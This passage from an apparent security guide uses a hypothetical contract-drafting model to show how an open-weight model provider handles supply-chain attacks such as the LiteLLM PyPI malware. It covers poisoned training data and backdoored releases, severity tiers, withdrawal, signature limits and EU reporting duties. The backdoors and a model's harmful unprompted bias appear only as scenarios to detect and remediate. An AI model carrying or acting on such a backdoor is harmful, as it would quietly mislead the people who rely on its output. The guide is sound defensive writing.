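A search for known vulnerabilities would have found nothing in the first hour, because nobody had reported the malicious code yet. A comparison with LiteLLM's source repository would have raised suspicion, because neither version had a matching tag or release on GitHub (*The LiteLLM PyPI Attack*, 2026).

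A rule to wait a week before installing any new version would have avoided both releases, but it would also break a 48-hour deadline for critical fixes. The contract firm can reduce the conflict by applying the week's wait only to routine updates. On a machine that outsiders can't reach, a critical fix can wait 24 hours, which still meets the deadline and would have avoided the LiteLLM attack. On a public server, where OpenEMR's users had less than a day to act, the firm should check the release against the source repository and install it at once, or switch the server off until it can.

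Waiting to install new packages works only because other people install them sooner. FutureSearch's crash revealed the attack, and if everyone had waited a week, the discovery might have come a week later. Companies that scan new packages automatically would probably still find some attacks.

Reverting to an earlier version doesn't undo password theft. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* relays advice to replace every credential the malware could have reached and, in many cases, to rebuild the machine from a clean state. For the contract firm, those credentials might include its hub password and the login for its signing account. The firm would also have to distrust any weights saved on that machine since the installation.

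### Why faults in weights fit the scores badly

Suppose the contract model favours the landlord in one lease out of fifty, although nobody asked it to. The model leaks no secret data and nothing stops working, so the analyst must decide whether a one-sided clause counts as altered data. If it doesn't, the impact measured by CVSS is zero and so is the score. If it does, and the analyst rates the alteration as high, the score is 6.5, near the top of the medium range, assuming the other answers are the same as in the loader example.

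The right tier also depends on how people use the model. A lawyer who reads every clause will catch most of the bad leases, but a letting agency that sends them out automatically will catch none. The firm can't see what its downloaders do, so it should assume the riskiest use that its model card allows.

A fault in the weights can't be patched like ordinary software, because nobody knows which of the 8 billion numbers to change to make leases fair. The firm has to correct its data and train again, and the new model may behave differently in ways unrelated to leases. Sotiropoulos advises developers to test a major update as if it were a new model, and suggests that an open-access provider invite outside experts to attack it. The firm would need to repeat its 1,200 test prompts, have people read the replies, and make and test a new 4-bit copy, which together with the retraining would take more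 than 48 hours.

It makes more sense for the firm to set two limits, one for warning people and one for the repair. The following tiers are an illustration and don't come from the guide or any standard:

| Tier | Possible finding | Warn users within | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | A published file runs hidden code, or an intruder has signed a release as the firm | 24 hours | Clean files within 48 hours |
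| High | Training has raised the failure rate on harmful requests from 4.4% to 42.7%, or tests confirm a backdoor | 48 hours | Retrained model, if possible within 30 days |
| Medium | One lease in fifty favours the landlord | 14 days | Next release |
| Low | The inventory gives the wrong date for a dataset | Next release | Next release |

A fault should move up a tier if somebody is already exploiting it or if customers let the model act without a person checking. The firm should also rate a credibly suspected fault as high until it has run the tests, because confirming a backdoor is slow and waiting would delay the warning.

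### Withdrawing a release

Suppose the firm retests releases 1.1 and 2.0, which its inventory linked to the 300 poisoned clauses, and confirms a backdoor in both. Release 2.1 is clean. The firm first has to stop new downloads, either by removing the files from the repository's history or by making the repository private. If it only deleted the weights from the main branch, the hub would keep the earlier commits, and a customer's program pinned to one of them would continue to fetch the old weights. The firm should keep its account name, since a stranger could register it if the firm gave it up. It also needs a private copy of the backdoored releases for its investigation.

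On the same day, the firm publishes a notice that lists the hashes of the affected files, including the 4-bit copies. In it, the firm describes what the backdoor does, tells people to stop using both releases, and directs them to release 2.1. Sotiropoulos recommends forums and an accessible web page for such news, in addition to the changelog and mailing list. The firm should leave out the exact trigger at first, because anyone who knows it could use it against people who haven't yet replaced the model.

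The signatures on releases 1.1 and 2.0 will still pass verification, because the firm did sign those files and Sigstore's log keeps the entries permanently. Revoking the certificate would achieve nothing, since it expired minutes after the signing. If the firm had used a long-lived key instead, revoking it would also cast doubt on every good release signed with that key. The practical answer is for the firm to publish a signed list of withdrawn hashes on its own website. Customers would have to add a step to their own scripts to check the list before they load a model.

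Rollback means returning to a version the firm still trusts. This is easy here because release 2.1 exists. If the reward model had been poisoned, all four releases would be suspect, and the firm's best hope would be the comparison version it had trained without that model, if it had kept the files. Sotiropoulos advises open-access providers to keep secure copies of their models and training data, and to run automated tests on an old version before republishing it. He also accepts that there may be no good version to restore. An older release can bring back faults the firm has since fixed, so the notice should list those too.

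If no clean version exists, the firm trains a corrected one from the original base model, not from an affected release, and gives it a new version number, inventory and signature. Reusing the old number would leave customers with two different models called 2.0.

The firm then contacts people who have built on the bad releases. Hugging Face lists models whose makers declare a parent, so the firm can post a warning on each of those pages. Models with no declared parent are harder to find, because the firm has to suspect a particular model before it can use the tests of parentage to confirm the link. Makers of derived models shouldn't assume that their own fine-tuning removed the backdoor. To check, they need the firm's test prompts, which the firm can send privately.

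### Copies that remain in use

Withdrawing a published model does not delete the copies on other people's computers. In April 2024, researchers at Microsoft withdrew their language model WizardLM-2 about a day after its release because they had forgotten a required test for toxic replies. Other people had already downloaded the model and posted copies, and more than a year later at least one commercial service still offered the largest version. In August 2024, the company Runway deleted its page for Stable Diffusion 1.5, a popular image generator, and users soon re-uploaded the same weights under another account.

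Nobody seems to have measured how long withdrawn models typically remain in use. These two cases show that copies can outlast a withdrawal, but both models were famous, and people may have less reason to preserve an obscure contract model. The 43-day median for software patches is only a rough comparison, because administrators have tools that detect missing patches, whereas nothing checks for withdrawal notices on behalf of a file of weights on a laptop.

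Sotiropoulos suggests automatic updates for both code and weights, which would reduce how long bad copies stay in use. But an automatic update can also deliver the attack, as the cases of LiteLLM's users and the people who let their software fetch Mir2k's latest template show. A better compromise for the contract firm is to alert customers automatically and let them decide whether to update. For customers who can't update, the guide recommends extra protection, such as running the old model in isolation. That helps against harmful code but not against a clause that favours the landlord. The firm can at least record which release each paying customer runs and telephone those who need to change.

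### When EU law requires a report

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for software and connected devices on the EU market. Most of its duties start on 11 December 2027 (Orrick, *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, 2026), but the duty to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents began on 11 September 2026 (NCSC Ireland, *EU Cyber Resilience Act*). Firms must send an early warning within 24 hours and the main notification within 72 hours, through a platform run by the EU's cyber security agency (itcko, *Cyber Resilience Act*, 2026). For an exploited vulnerability, the final report is due within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available, which could be months later if the firm has to retrain the model.

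The firm may still be subject to the CRA even if it gives the model away. CRA Experts' *Open source and the CRA* places a hobby project outside the law if it has no revenue and no paid support, but the contract firm sells support. The CRA's preamble treats charging for technical support as a sign of commercial activity unless the charge only recovers costs. A firm that profits from support is therefore probably a manufacturer under the CRA. It could still qualify for the AI Act's open-source exemption, because the two laws use different tests.

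It is less clear whether the EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers weights. BCLP's *The Cyber Resilience Act's obligations for open source software* quotes the Act's definition of software as the part of an information system "which consists of computer code". Weights are only numbers, but they determine what the program does, and a release usually includes a chat template, which is code. Thomas Murray's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) counts the treatment of open-source software among the Act's most contested questions. On 27 July 2026 the European Commission issued guidance on it, but only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding answer.

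If the Act does apply, whether the firm must report a fault depends on its type. TechTarget explains that routine bugs and flaws fixed before any attack don't have to be reported, while severe incidents include somebody introducing malicious code into a product. The firm would have to report an intruder who hid a program in its model files, but not an accidental preference for landlords. A backdoor in the weights that somebody was using would fall in the disputed area. The duty also covers older releases, and opensourcesolutions.pro gives the example of a device sold in 2021 and still in service.

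The date is also open to argument for open-source stewards, organisations such as foundations that support open software without selling it. Article 24 of the Act extends the reporting duty to them and doesn't apply until December 2027, but TechTarget and opensourcesolutions.pro both say stewards have had to report since September.

The Act exempts small firms from fines for missing the 24-hour deadline, but not from the duty to report. Until a court or regulator decides how the Act treats weights, the contract firm would be wise to report any attack that involves malicious code in its files, and to take legal advice now on whether a backdoor in the weights would also have to be reported.
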